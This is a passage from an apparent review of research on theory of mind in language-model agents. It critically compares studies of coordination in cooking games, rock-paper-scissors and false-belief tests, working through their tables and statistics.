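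The researchers tested the agent in burrito kitchens with 12 trained networks as partners. They had given these networks extra rewards or penalties for particular jobs: plating and washing in the logistics group, chopping and cooking rice in the cooking group, and fetching mushrooms and rice in the sourcing group. The layouts were an open kitchen, a ring and a version of Forced Coordination. The table gives the average scores of four versions of the agent, all using GPT-4o, in the open kitchen and the ring. The averages in the last row are calculated from the published scores.

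| Layout and partners | No belief | Belief in prompt only | Interruption only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, logistics | 1,080 | 1,190 | 1,405 | 1,533 |
| Open, cooking | 274 | 263 | 305 | 337 |
| Open, sourcing | 1,015 | 1,110 | 1,325 | 1,420 |
| Ring, logistics | 212 | 566 | 610 | 663 |
| Ring, cooking | 215 | 264 | 225 | 231 |
| Ring, sourcing | 607 | 439 | 475 | 506 |
| Average | 567 | 639 | 724 | 782 |

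Interruption accounts for most of the gain. It raises the average score by 157 points even when the belief is left out of the language model's prompt, while adding the belief to the prompt without interruption raises it by about 70. In Forced Coordination, all four versions failed almost completely, scoring between 7 and 18.

Scores varied a lot around these averages. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the full agent and the version that couldn't interrupt itself excluded zero only with the logistics and sourcing partners in the open kitchen. With the sourcing partners in the ring, the version without a belief had the highest average, but its standard deviation was 582 around a mean of 607.

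The label "No belief" is also slightly misleading. According to the appendix, every version receives a description of the kitchen that includes a guess at the partner's intention, generated by simple code from the partner's position and what the partner is holding. The table therefore shows the value of adding a better partner model to a crude one. This reduced version scored 1,080 with the logistics partners in the open kitchen, where ProAgent scored 732. More than 40 per cent of the full agent's lead over ProAgent there must come from something other than the Bayesian belief and the interruptions.

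### A timer does as well

Interruption might help simply because the language model gets to think again more often. The researchers checked this by replacing the contradiction test with three other triggers and leaving the belief in the prompt. Averaged over the same six settings, the results were:

| What interrupts the plan | Average score | Fresh plans per episode |
|---|---|---|
| A contradiction | 782 | 4 |
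| A timer, every ten steps | 788 | 51 |
| The partner finishing a job or holding a useful item | 745 | 107 |
| A second language model's judgement | 794 | 94 |

A timer that runs regardless of what the partner does scored as well as the contradiction test, so the gain in points seems to come from being able to drop an old plan at all. Watching the partner doesn't produce more burritos, but it lets the agent drop old plans with about a twelfth as many interruptions, which saves money and would save time in a game with a running clock.

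The timer version still had the belief in its prompt, so the partner model may have helped it choose better jobs after each interruption. Testing a timer version without the belief would show whether it did, but the researchers don't report such a test.

One of the researchers' measures looks more favourable to partner modelling. It records how often the agent had correctly identified the partner's job but chose, or continued with, a job that didn't complement it. In the open kitchen this rate was 41 per cent for ProAgent and 20 per cent for BayesBeliefAgent, although both identified the partner's job about equally well. The researchers interpret this as a gap between literal theory of mind (predicting the partner) and functional theory of mind (acting well in response).

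A hand-written list defines which jobs count as complementary, regardless of the state of the kitchen. If the partner is preparing rice, the agent may prepare meat or mushrooms, deal with plates or assemble a burrito. Starting on rice as well counts as a failure, even when the kitchen needs two portions. The full agent's prompt also suggests complementary jobs to the language model, so the measure partly reflects whether the model follows those suggestions.

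Two earlier methods that use trained networks, GAMMA and TALENTS, played with the same partners. At least one of them beat BayesBeliefAgent with GPT-4o in seven of the nine combinations of layout and partner group. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 raised the score in some settings and lowered it in others. The researchers conclude that the language model's planning is now the main bottleneck.

### Hypotheses in words

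BayesBeliefAgent can only recognise jobs on a fixed list. An earlier agent had no such list, because a language model described the partner's strategy in its own words. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, had the model write a hypothesis about the partner and use it to predict the partner's next behaviour. A hypothesis earns r = 1 for a correct prediction and r = −1 for a wrong one, and its value V changes by

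V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

Once V passes 0.7, the agent bases its plans on that hypothesis. Until then, it uses its newest hypothesis and keeps up to five of the best old ones in reserve. If V starts at 0, four correct predictions in a row raise it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. One mistake then lowers it to 0.76 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.23, and it takes three more correct predictions to pass 0.7 again.

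The cooking test used a kitchen much like Asymmetric Advantages, but with tomatoes instead of onions. The partners ranged from skilled to completely unresponsive. Hypothetical Minds had the highest average reward with each partner, over five episodes per condition. Its advantage was significant only with partners who did some work. With the unresponsive partner, the other language-model agents also did fairly well, since they just had to fill the pot and deliver soup repeatedly.

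This is the pattern we would expect if the hypotheses helped the agent use its partner's work. One of the comparison agents, PlanReAct, differed only in lacking the component that forms and tests hypotheses, so that component does seem to help. But it also gives the language model many more chances to reason, with up to eight calls each time the agent updates its view of the partner. And some of the simpler agents' failures could have been reduced without any hypothesis about the partner. For example, they struggled when they tried to add tomatoes to a full pot, and a rule to check the pot first would have helped.

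Cross and colleagues tested the component's parts separately, but in a competitive game based on rock, paper, scissors. Scoring and refining the hypotheses helped in that game, but we don't know how much each part contributed in the cooking game.

In the BayesBeliefAgent study's burrito kitchens, an adapted version of Hypothetical Minds did about as well as ProAgent. With the logistics partners, for example, it scored 388 to ProAgent's 313 in the ring but 608 to 732 in the open kitchen. So its advantage over simpler language-model agents didn't carry over reliably to another kitchen.

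### Orders of theory of mind

All the agents described so far try to predict their partner. The partner may also be trying to predict the agent, and when both cooks do this, they can get in each other's way. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, studied how deep this reasoning should go.

They define the *order* of an agent's theory of mind recursively. Let Q be the expected future reward of an action in kitchen state s:

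- *Order 0* treats the partner as part of the scenery and chooses the action a with the highest Q(s, a).
- *Order 1* works out which action b an order-0 partner would take, and chooses the a with the highest Q(s, b, a).
- *Order 2* works out which action b an order-1 partner would take, and chooses the best response to that.

An agent of order k predicts what a partner of order k − 1 will do and responds to that prediction. In practice, a language model (Llama 3.3 70B) reasons by answering these questions in turn, and the agent doesn't compute Q.

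Suppose two cooks, each holding an onion, want the same free tile in front of the pot. An order-0 cook walks onto it. An order-1 cook expects its partner to do that, so it waits. An order-2 cook expects its partner to wait, so it walks. If an order-0 cook meets an order-1 cook, the order-0 cook goes first and the other follows. Two order-0 cooks block each other, as do an order-0 cook and an order-2 cook, and two order-1 cooks both wait.

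To produce many such ties, Mu and colleagues redesigned Cramped Room to be perfectly symmetrical. It has one pot, one serving area, two onion dispensers and two dish dispensers. They measured how many steps a pair needed to cook and deliver one soup. Runs that failed counted as 100 steps. The averages over 30 runs were:

| | Order 0 as cook 2 | Order 1 as cook 2 | Order 2 as cook 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
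| **Order 0 as cook 1** | 100.0 | 44.2 | 95.0 |
| **Order 1 as cook 1** | 43.8 | 96.4 | 48.9 |
| **Order 2 as cook 1** | 99.1 | 51.0 | 83.5 |

Pairs whose theory-of-mind orders differed by one did well, and the others nearly always failed or took very long. An order-2 agent paired with an order-0 partner did no better than a second order-0 agent would have. Mu and colleagues conclude that deeper reasoning doesn't help by itself, and that success depends on whether the two orders fit together.

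The "belief" in these definitions is just a predicted action. The agent doesn't represent what its partner has seen or whether the partner is mistaken about the pot. At order 2, the agent does represent what its partner expects it to do next, and that expectation can be wrong. This is the third explanation of the step aside at the pot. The definitions don't cover anything else the partner might believe.

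When two moves tie, orders 0 and 2 always go and order 1 always gives way. A cook that always yielded at ties would therefore resolve them with an order-0 or order-2 partner just as an order-1 cook does, without predicting anything. Two such cooks would get stuck, as two order-1 cooks do.

Even a coin toss could break such ties. Suppose a cook that has just been in a tie goes or waits with equal probability. The tie breaks when one cook goes and the other waits, which has a one-half chance of happening at each attempt, whether the partner always goes, always waits or also tosses a coin. A tie would thus last two attempts on average, whatever the partner's order of reasoning. Mu and colleagues tested neither the coin toss nor the rule to yield, so we can't tell how much of the roughly 50-step advantage requires recursive reasoning.

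### Working out the partner's order

Mu and colleagues propose an adaptive agent with no fixed order. It simulates order-0, order-1 and order-2 partners and uses each to predict the real partner's next action. It acts on one of the three predictions, then checks which were right.

The agent was tested with two ways of choosing which simulated partner's prediction to use. Follow-the-Leader counts each simulated partner's mistakes and uses the prediction of the one with the fewest. Hedge gives each simulated partner a weight, starting at 1, and multiplies it by e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 after each mistake. It then picks a partner at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

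Suppose the agent and its partner both head for the tile by the pot, and the partner keeps going. The simulated order-0 and order-2 partners predicted this, but the order-1 partner predicted that it would wait. The weights for orders 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 0.37 and 1, or 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42 as shares of the total. At the next tie, the agent will expect its partner to go with probability 0.84, so it will usually give way. It still can't tell whether the partner is of order 0 or order 2, but this doesn't matter at a tie like this because both would go.

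In one recorded game, the agent learned nothing in the first four steps because the cooks didn't need to coordinate. At step 5, both approached the pot. The order-0 partner bumped into the agent, which gave way at the next step. In another game, an order-1 partner stayed where it was, and the agent went ahead with its onion.

The method worked well in this kitchen. With fixed-order partners, the adaptive agent took 44 to 52 steps using Follow-the-Leader and 47 to 55 using Hedge, averaged over the two starting positions, which is close to the 44 to 51 steps of the well-matched pairs. Two adaptive agents together finished in about 51 steps with either method. However, in a simpler game where two players score by choosing different options, two Follow-the-Leader agents always scored nothing because they kept switching options at the same time. Hedge's random choices mostly avoided this.

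Mu and colleagues then mixed different types of agent, including a greedy planner from the original game's software and a network trained in a population. These are the average completion times:

| Agent | Steps |
|---|---|
| Adaptive, Follow-the-Leader | 48.1 |
| Population-trained network | 49.1 |
| Adaptive, Hedge | 49.2 |
| Greedy planner | 54.1 |
| Order 1 | 56.0 |
| Order 2 | 60.4 |
| Order 0 | 64.6 |

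The population-trained network, which has no built-in theory of mind, was one step slower than the best adaptive agent and as fast as the other, but its results varied more from game to game. The greedy planner beat every language-model agent with a fixed order. The adaptive language-model agents clearly did better than the fixed-order ones, but only about as well as a small network with ordinary training.

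The adaptive agent usually treated the greedy planner as an order-0 partner, with an average weight of 0.93 under Follow-the-Leader and 0.75 under Hedge. For the population-trained network, the weights were 0.80 and 0.55. Mu and colleagues take this as a sign that neither partner has a genuine theory of mind. They may well be right, but the weights only show which simulated partner made the best predictions. A program that always gives way would look like an order-1 partner, but that wouldn't show that it has a theory of mind.

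Matching theory-of-mind orders also matters less when several actions would work. Mu and colleagues gave the players in the simpler game a third option and made the language model's choices more random. Two order-0 players, who had scored 0 out of 75 when each remembered only the partner's last choice, now averaged 40.5. The score for an order-1 player with an order-2 partner fell from 75 to 46.5. Since both conditions changed at once, we can't tell which had the larger effect. In an ordinary kitchen, a cook who finds the pot occupied can often do something else useful, so such clashes should do less harm there.

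### Five games with the same partner

The adaptive agent learns about its partner over the course of one soup. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a much newer language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, learns over several games with the same partner, using a harness like ProAgent's. When models had to choose single moves instead, they often failed at jobs that needed only one cook.

The kitchen has a divider down the middle, and each recipe needs one ingredient from each side. The two cooks can't talk. They succeed if they deliver any one of the recipes in time, so they mainly have to settle on the same one. Each round is five games with the same partner. Before every game, the model receives a summary of what both cooks did in the earlier games of that round. It starts each round with no memory of previous rounds.

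The partners were trained networks that adapt to the agent. In one setting, every partner could make all three recipes. In the other, each partner could make only two of the six recipes, and the agent had to discover which two. The last column shows the standard deviation of the success rate across partners, calculated from the published figures.

| Partners | First game | Fifth game | Average | Spread across partners |
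|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can make every recipe | 87% | 92% | 89% | 5 points |
| Can make two of six | 16% | 46% | 33% | 14 points |

With partners who could make everything, the small rise over five games could be chance (p = 0.36). The model had little to learn because these partners tended to follow whichever recipe the agent started, so an agent can do well with all of them by sticking to one recipe.

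With the limited partners, the rise from 16 to 46 per cent is far too large to be chance, so GPT-6.1 Sol did adapt to its partner, but slowly. A simple agent could repeat a recipe that has worked and otherwise try one that hasn't failed yet. If the partner went along with any recipe the partner could make, this agent would succeed in the first game with probability 2/6, or 33 per cent, and in the next four with probabilities of 60, 80, 93 and 100 per cent. Real partners wouldn't always cooperate so smoothly, but this rule gives an idea of how much the model could have learned from its five summaries.

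Biswas and colleagues compared the model with small networks from their own method, nested training. A level-1 network trains with scripted cooks that each make one recipe, and it learns to wait and see which recipe its partner is making. The researchers then freeze several level-1 networks and train a level-2 network with them. Because its partners always wait, the level-2 network learns to go first. The levels alternate between following and leading, much as the orders alternate between going and waiting at the pot, but the networks learn this pattern through training, without reasoning explicitly about what anyone expects.

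Freezing the partners during training prevents the networks from developing conventions that work only with each other. Networks that had trained jointly succeeded in every game with their training partners but in only about 19 per cent of games with other partners. For level-2 networks of six designs, switching to other partners lowered the success rate by 5 to 28 percentage points.

With partners who could make every recipe, the level-2 network succeeded in 82 per cent of games, slightly fewer than GPT-6.1 Sol. With the limited partners it succeeded in 77 per cent, more than twice GPT-6.1 Sol's rate. The network had learned to find out during the game what its partner could do, by picking up one ingredient and holding it. The partner typically fetched the matching ingredient after 12 steps if it could make a recipe with the one being held, and after 29 steps if it couldn't. When the ingredient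 didn't suit the partner, the network switched to a suitable one in 61 per cent of games.

The network adapts to its partner's abilities. It learned in training to discover them by picking up one ingredient and watching what the partner does next. It had also practised with many networks of the same kind as those in the test, while GPT-6.1 Sol had never played with any. The comparison would be fairer if the language model were told to test its partner in the same way.

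## Asking agents what their partner believes

When an agent steps aside, we can't tell from the move alone what it expects its partner to do. If the agent is a language model, researchers can pause the game just before the move and ask what its partner wants, what the partner will do next, or what the partner thinks the agent is doing. To score its answers, they need to know the correct ones, which aren't always easy to establish.

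### Stopping the game to ask

Researchers first used this method on people. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes two common ways to measure how well someone understands a situation: pausing the task now and then to ask about it, and surveying them afterwards. Kolb and Feigh (2024), in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, paused the cooking game every 30 seconds to ask the human cook two multiple-choice questions. The cook worked with a simple program and saw only the objects in a semicircle in front of them.

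Kolb and Feigh tested whether a robot could predict the answers by tracking what the person had seen. Its predictions agreed moderately well with people's answers. In one example, a person puts down a plate where the robot can't see it. The robot still treats the plate as being in the person's hands, and it attributes the same outdated belief to the person, who knows the plate has been put down.

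Researchers can pause a game at any point and question a language-model agent without affecting its later play. They copy the agent's conversation, put the question to the copy and let the original continue. A person, by contrast, may watch the pots more closely after answering a question about them.

Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *TOM2VEC*, put three multiple-choice questions to language-model cooks:

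- *Belief*: what does your partner believe you are trying to do?
- *Desire*: which job is your partner trying to complete?
- *Action*: which of the game's six actions will your partner take next?

Each question has six options, so random guessing would be right 16.7 per cent of the time. Each question was asked at 300 moments sampled from games, whereas Agashe and colleagues chose difficult moments for their question set. The belief question is about the third explanation of the step aside, in which the agent has a belief about what its partner believes.

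### Where the right answers come from

Researchers can check answers to the action question against what the partner does next, but the game doesn't record the partner's desires or beliefs. The partner was also a language model, so Sivakumaran and colleagues asked it about them. They had it continue from its own reasoning and choose which job it was trying to complete and what it thought the other cook was trying to do. They treated its choices as the correct answers.

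So an agent can understand its partner correctly and still get the question wrong. If the partner misreports its job one time in five, an agent that always identified the real job would score 80 per cent, while one that always predicted the partner's report would score 100.

There is good reason to doubt such reports. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that language models lack "process consistency". Their explanation of an answer can be convincing yet have very little to do with how they reached it.

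Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, found a related problem using a word game. Alice and Bob share four secret keywords. Each turn, Alice receives a three-digit code and gives a hint for each digit. If the keywords are star, jazz, thunder and plane, and the code is 2-3-4, she might say "bass, Zeus, takeoff". Bob knows the keywords and has to work out the code. An eavesdropper, Eve, has to guess it from the hints and the codes of earlier turns. The game doesn't require navigation or object tracking, so weakness at either can't explain a model's failures.

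Lupu and colleagues asked Eve to guess the keywords. In a separate prompt, they revealed the keywords and asked what she had thought the keywords were beforehand. Most models' answers reflected that Eve couldn't have known the real ones. But no model reproduced its earlier guess more than 10 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had turned off random variation in the answers where they could.

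This test is demanding because the model has to match its earlier guess without seeing it. The cooking partner can reread its own reasoning, so it probably reports its current job more accurately. But rereading may not help it report what it believes about the other cook. If its reasoning never mentioned the other cook's plans, it has to come up with a belief when asked.

The answer options also fit the game poorly. "Pick up cooked ingredient" and "Place cooked ingredient on plate" are separate options, but a cook in this kitchen does both at once by interacting with the pot while holding a dish. The options omit switching on the pot, which this version of the game requires, and getting out of the way.

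Researchers could avoid self-reports by using a partner whose program contains an explicit goal, or by inferring what the partner knows from what it has seen. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the second approach in a set of household tasks, where an agent counts as knowing a fact if it has observed it or received it in a message. This rule is clear, but an agent may see something and fail to take it in.

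### Training on a partner's thoughts

The three questions were a check on a new training method, ToM2Vec. For each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model reads or writes, it computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. ToM2Vec trains an agent to predict hidden states from its partner's reasoning. It works as follows:

1. Two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, share a kitchen. One of them, the partner, writes out its reasoning about what to do next.
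2. The training program divides this text into eight parts with about the same number of sentences, and takes the hidden state from the middle of each. It adds the hidden states from the start and end of the text, which makes ten.
3. The other copy, the tested agent, sees the kitchen and its own past actions but not its partner's reasoning. It produces ten hidden states of its own, using each one as the input for the next instead of turning it into a word. These are its *latent tokens*.
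4. Training adjusts the agent so that its ten latent tokens become more like the partner's ten hidden states.

The training minimises the loss

L = 1 − ¹⁄₁₀ [ cos(ẑ₁, z₁) + … + cos(ẑ₁₀, z₁₀) ]

where each z is one of the partner's hidden states and each ẑ is the agent's prediction of it. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The score of the game plays no part in the training.

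The agent has no access to its partner's reasoning during a test. It first produces ten latent tokens, which stay in its context while it reasons in words and chooses a single move. Producing these tokens adds about 1.2 seconds to a decision that already takes 11.5 seconds on the researchers' hardware.

Sivakumaran and colleagues argue that describing a partner in words tends to commit the agent to one guess, while latent tokens can represent several possibilities at once. The loss does encourage this, because if partners in a given situation think about onions half the time and dishes the other half, the best prediction lies between the two. But words aren't necessarily worse, since an agent could also write that its partner wants either an onion or a dish.

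### Half of a 23-point gap

Sivakumaran and colleagues compared eight agents in three of the standard kitchens, with 30 random seeds for each. The agents and their partner were all based on Qwen3-8B. One agent received the partner's intention and next action, taken from the partner's own next turn. It averaged 23 points more than the untrained agent, or slightly more than one soup per game. The last column shows how much of that gap each agent closed, calculated from the published averages.

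| Agent | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Average | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90.0 | 91.3 | 102.7 | 94.7 | 0% |
| Prompted to think about the partner | 86.7 | 96.0 | 106.7 | 96.4 | 7% |
| Prompted to take the partner's perspective first (SimToM) | 90.7 | 94.0 | 105.3 | 96.7 | 9% |
| Trained to summarise the partner's thoughts in words | 92.0 | 98.7 | 102.0 | 97.6 | 13% |
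| Majority vote over three answers | 91.3 | 97.3 | 107.3 | 98.7 | 17% |
| Adaptive agent of Mu and colleagues | 92.7 | 102.7 | 101.3 | 98.9 | 18% |
| ToM2Vec | 98.0 | 107.7 | 114.3 | 106.7 | 52% |
| Supplied with the partner's thoughts | 110 | 118 | 125 | 117.7 | 100% |

The voting agent has no model of its partner. It works out its next move three times and takes the most common answer, which removes some careless mistakes. It still averaged 2.3 points more than the agent prompted to think about its partner. That difference is small enough that it could be chance, but the result gives no reason to credit the prompted agent's gain to theory of mind. In Cramped Room, the prompt lowered the score.

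ToM2Vec's 12-point gain is much better supported. ToM2Vec beat every alternative in every kitchen, and 16 of its 18 differences from the six untrained, prompted, text-trained, voting and adaptive agents were statistically significant. The two exceptions were against voting and the adaptive agent in Cramped Room.

Some of ToM2Vec's 12-point gain may come from something other than information about its partner, so the gain doesn't show that ToM2Vec has half as much of that information as the best-informed agent. The partner's reasoning also covers the kitchen, such as which pot needs an onion. An agent that learns to predict this reasoning may become better at planning in general, or may benefit from ten extra steps of computation before it starts writing. A useful control would train another agent in the same way, but on the reasoning that a cook in its own position would write. If that agent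 also gained 12 points, the improvement would have little to do with modelling the partner.

The researchers also tried the method in other games, with less consistent evidence. In a six-party negotiation, the share of games that ended in a deal rose from 62 to 71 per cent. In the main text, the researchers call this significantly better than all the alternatives, but the tests in the appendix give p-values between 0.078 and 0.607.

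### A better partner is worth more

ToM2Vec trains with only one kind of partner, a copy of Qwen3-8B. Sivakumaran and colleagues therefore also paired the agent with Gemma-4-E4B, another small model, and with the much stronger GPT-5.4. These are the average scores across the three kitchens, with 20 seeds for each:

| Partner | Untrained agent | ToM2Vec agent | Gain in points | Gain in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
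| Qwen3-8B | 95.7 | 106.3 | 10.7 | 11% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 80.7 | 89.0 | 8.3 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 167.3 | 184.7 | 17.3 | 10% |

The gain carried over to both unfamiliar partners, which is good evidence of partner robustness, but it was only three points with Gemma in Cramped Room.

Using a stronger partner raised scores far more than improving the agent's model of its partner. Replacing the untrained agent's Qwen3-8B partner with GPT-5.4 raised the average by about 72 points, from 95.7 to 167.3, and ToM2Vec then added another 17. The pairs with Qwen3-8B were losing most of their points because a weak model was doing half of the cooking. Comparisons between teams therefore have to use the same partner, because otherwise a better cook could easily be mistaken for better teamwork.

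The percentages in the last column are also very similar. We would expect this if the training had made the agent a slightly better cook with any partner, but a partner model that works equally well for every partner could produce the same pattern. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could pair both agents with a cook that never moves. If the ToM2Vec agent still made 10 per cent more soup, it would have to be cooking better, since there would be no partner actions to predict.

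### How well the agents answered

The three questions were meant to show whether the latent tokens contain information about the partner. These are the percentages of answers that matched the partner's reports or, for the last question, its next action:

| Agent | Belief | Desire | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Untrained | 41.7 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Prompted to think about the partner | 40.0 | 55.0 | 56.3 |
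| Majority vote | 44.0 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| Trained to summarise in words | 46.7 | 59.3 | 61.3 |
| Adaptive agent of Mu and colleagues | 45.7 | 60.3 | 60.0 |
| ToM2Vec | 52.3 | 62.3 | 64.0 |

With 300 answers per question, each figure has a margin of error of nearly 6 points. ToM2Vec's lead of 9 to 11 points over the untrained agent is probably real, but its lead over the next-best agent on each question could be due to chance.

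Chance is too easy a standard here, because what a cook is holding often shows what it will do next. A cook with an onion is usually taking it to a pot, and a cook with a soup is usually about to serve it. Suppose a rule that looks only at what the partner is holding is right 50 per cent of the time when the partner's hands are empty and 80 per cent of the time otherwise. If the partner's hands are empty at half of the sampled moments, the rule scores 65 per cent on the desire question, which is more than ToM2Vec. The rule's numbers are invented, but its real accuracy would be easy to measure.

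Both cooks can see the kitchen, so the partner will often know what the agent is doing. The agent can then answer the belief question correctly by naming its own current job, without considering the partner's view. The most informative moments are those when the partner has misread the agent, so researchers should report accuracy for those moments separately.

ToM2Vec may also have an unfair advantage on the belief and desire questions. It learned to predict the reasoning of a Qwen3-8B partner, and the correct answers come from prompting a partner to continue its reasoning. If the partner in this test was again Qwen3-8B, the agent may have learned that model's typical answers. The action question doesn't have this weakness, and ToM2Vec did improve on it.

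In the first of two further checks, Sivakumaran and colleagues used latent tokens to predict the text of the partner's reasoning. The model gave each token of the text an average probability of about 71 per cent when the latent tokens came from the partner's real situation, 59 per cent when they came from a different kitchen, and 62 per cent when they came from a partner intent on sabotage. These averages are geometric means calculated from the published perplexities. Latent tokens can clearly carry information about a partner. But the ones in this check came from the partner's own context, which an agent doesn't have during a game, and telling a helper from a saboteur is easier than telling two helpful cooks apart.

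The second check uses the same setup as the earlier example of inferring a goal from movement, with onions to the west and dishes to the east. As the partner walked east, the agent's estimate shifted toward reasoning about dishes and away from reasoning about onions, as it should. This shows that the agent responds to its partner's movements. The result would be more informative alongside the same test of the untrained model, which can also see which way the partner is walking.

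### The cupboard test

None of these questions involves a partner whom the researchers know to be mistaken about the kitchen. For that, they used a false-belief test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) retells a classic version, in which a boy called Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue kitchen cupboard. Sivakumaran and colleagues built a cooking-game layout with eight cupboards whose contents are hidden.

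The first cook puts three ingredients into three of the cupboards and leaves. A second cook, who knows where the ingredients are, moves them to three randomly chosen cupboards and leaves. The first cook then returns. An onlooker who has followed everything has to say where the first cook will look for each ingredient and, as a memory check, where each ingredient really is. The researchers repeated the test with 50 seeds.

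| Onlooker | Where the first cook will look | Where the ingredients are |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Prompted to think about the partner | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Trained to summarise in words | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Majority vote | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| ToM2Vec | 0.88 | 0.88 |

ToM2Vec tracked the ingredients no better than the untrained model, so Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that its theory of mind has improved. But voting, which used no training or partner model, did as well as ToM2Vec. Perhaps the untrained model could often solve the problem but made a mistake along the way.

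Fifty runs are too few to settle this. All the published accuracies are multiples of 0.02, which suggests that each run was scored once, as a pass or a failure. In that case, the untrained model passed 37 times (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.60 to 0.84) and ToM2Vec passed 44 times (0.76 to 0.94). If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, equally accurate agents would differ by at least this much about 7 per cent of the time. A comparison seed by seed might give a clearer result. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size would require about 120 independent runs per agent.

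*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) points out that someone can pass the Sally-Anne test by knowing that people tend to look for things where they last saw them, without understanding how beliefs cause actions. The same rule gives the right answer in the cupboard kitchen, and a larger sample would not resolve this more basic objection. Researchers could add runs in which the first cook stays and watches the ingredients move. A model that always names the original cupboards would fail those runs.

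The onlooker also has a much easier job than a cook. It has no soup to make, and it learns from the question that the first cook's expectations matter, which a cook would have to notice without help. Suppose an agent that is cooking has moved the last onion from the left cupboard to the right one, and its partner is now walking to the left one. An agent with a useful theory of mind might fetch the onion itself. An onlooker that correctly answers "the left cupboard" has shown only that, when asked, it can work out what the partner expects.

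Some newer tests require models to do more than answer a question. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a test that presents the model with a scenario in which a teammate, an opponent or the model itself is about to name the contents of a container, and scores the action the model chooses. Jones and co-authors designed a persuasion task in which players had to infer someone's beliefs and desires and then change that person's behaviour. People did significantly better than OpenAI's o1 at this task, but o1 did better in a version that required hardly any inference about the other person.

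### Predicting well and responding badly

Riemer and colleagues introduced the distinction between literal theory of mind (predicting a partner) and functional theory of mind (responding well to it). They argue that most benchmarks for language models measure only the literal kind. When testing people, testers assume that someone who makes a good prediction will also use it. Riemer and colleagues had language models play against extremely simple partners and showed that this assumption is unsafe for the models.

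In one experiment, a model played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors with a partner that always made the same choice. A win earned 1 point and a loss cost 1. Literal theory of mind was the share of the partner's moves that the model predicted correctly. The functional measure was *regret*, the average number of points lost per round compared with the best possible play:

regret = (1/T) Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

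Here T is the number of rounds, rₜ is what the model earned in round t, and r*ₜ is what the best response would have earned. Random play has a regret of 1, because it earns nothing on average and the best response wins every time. The last column shows the regret of a player that always chose the best response to the model's predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret | Regret if it followed its predictions |
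|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 predicted "rock" almost every time and then played nearly at random. Mixtral earned about 46 points over 100 rounds but would have earned 95 by following its own predictions. In a cooperative game where players score only if they choose the same option, Mixtral predicted 97 per cent of its partner's choices but lost 2.06 points a round, compared with 0.22 if it had followed its predictions. In a cooking game, an agent with this problem would say that its partner is about to fill the pot and then carry an onion there anyway.

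One likely reason for the gap is that the two tasks are very different for a language model. To predict the partner's move, it only has to continue a list in which the same word keeps appearing, and these models first learned to continue text. To choose its own move, it has to combine the prediction with the scoring rules. The prediction and the choice also come from separate prompts, so the prediction may not affect the choice.

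However, when Riemer and colleagues put accurate predictions into Mixtral's prompt, its regret in rock, paper, scissors was 0.64, no better than without them. When they told a newer model, Llama 3 70B, what its partner was about to do, the model's regret fell from 0.44 to 0.24, and to 0.15 when the prompt also stressed earning as many points as possible. The learning program still did better, without being told the rules or the partner's next move.

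Without the record of earlier rounds in its prompt, the informed Llama 3 had a regret of 1.28, worse than random play. Without the scoring rules, its regret was only 0.10. It was apparently repeating moves that had worked before, and could not work out from the rules that paper beats rock when the moves had unfamiliar names. In the prisoner's dilemma, removing either part helped, so the prompt may also have been too long.

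The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern, with the reasoning model playing almost perfectly while predicting its partner badly. It was less reliable with partners that reacted to its moves in a tit-for-tat style, losing 0.91 points a round in rock, paper, scissors and 4.79 in the prisoner's dilemma, where two cooperating players earn 8 each. These models all date from early 2025 or before, but their results show that neither predicting a partner well nor playing well guarantees the other.

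Low regret doesn't prove theory of mind in the usual sense, either. The learning program has the lowest or second-lowest regret in the table, and it only records which moves earned points. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since they define functional theory of mind by what an agent achieves and don't require it to represent anyone's mental state.

They also propose measuring how much a game rewards adapting to a partner by taking the best policy for one randomly chosen partner and calculating its regret with another. In the earlier kitchen where half the partners fetch onions and half serve, the average regret is 50 points per game, because the agent has the wrong policy half the time and loses 100 points when it does. But the measure doesn't account for good all-round policies such as the generalist, which reduced the value of knowing the partner in that kitchen to 20 points.

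### Knowing and acting in newer models

EnactToM tests both abilities in the same tasks with more recent models. Several agents share a simulated house. Each has private information, access to only some rooms and a limited number of messages. A task might require one agent to put a bowl on a table and another to know that it is there. At the end, the agents answer questions about what the others know. Before accepting a task, Juneja and colleagues checked that agents could complete it when given all the private information, so navigation alone is unlikely to explain failures.

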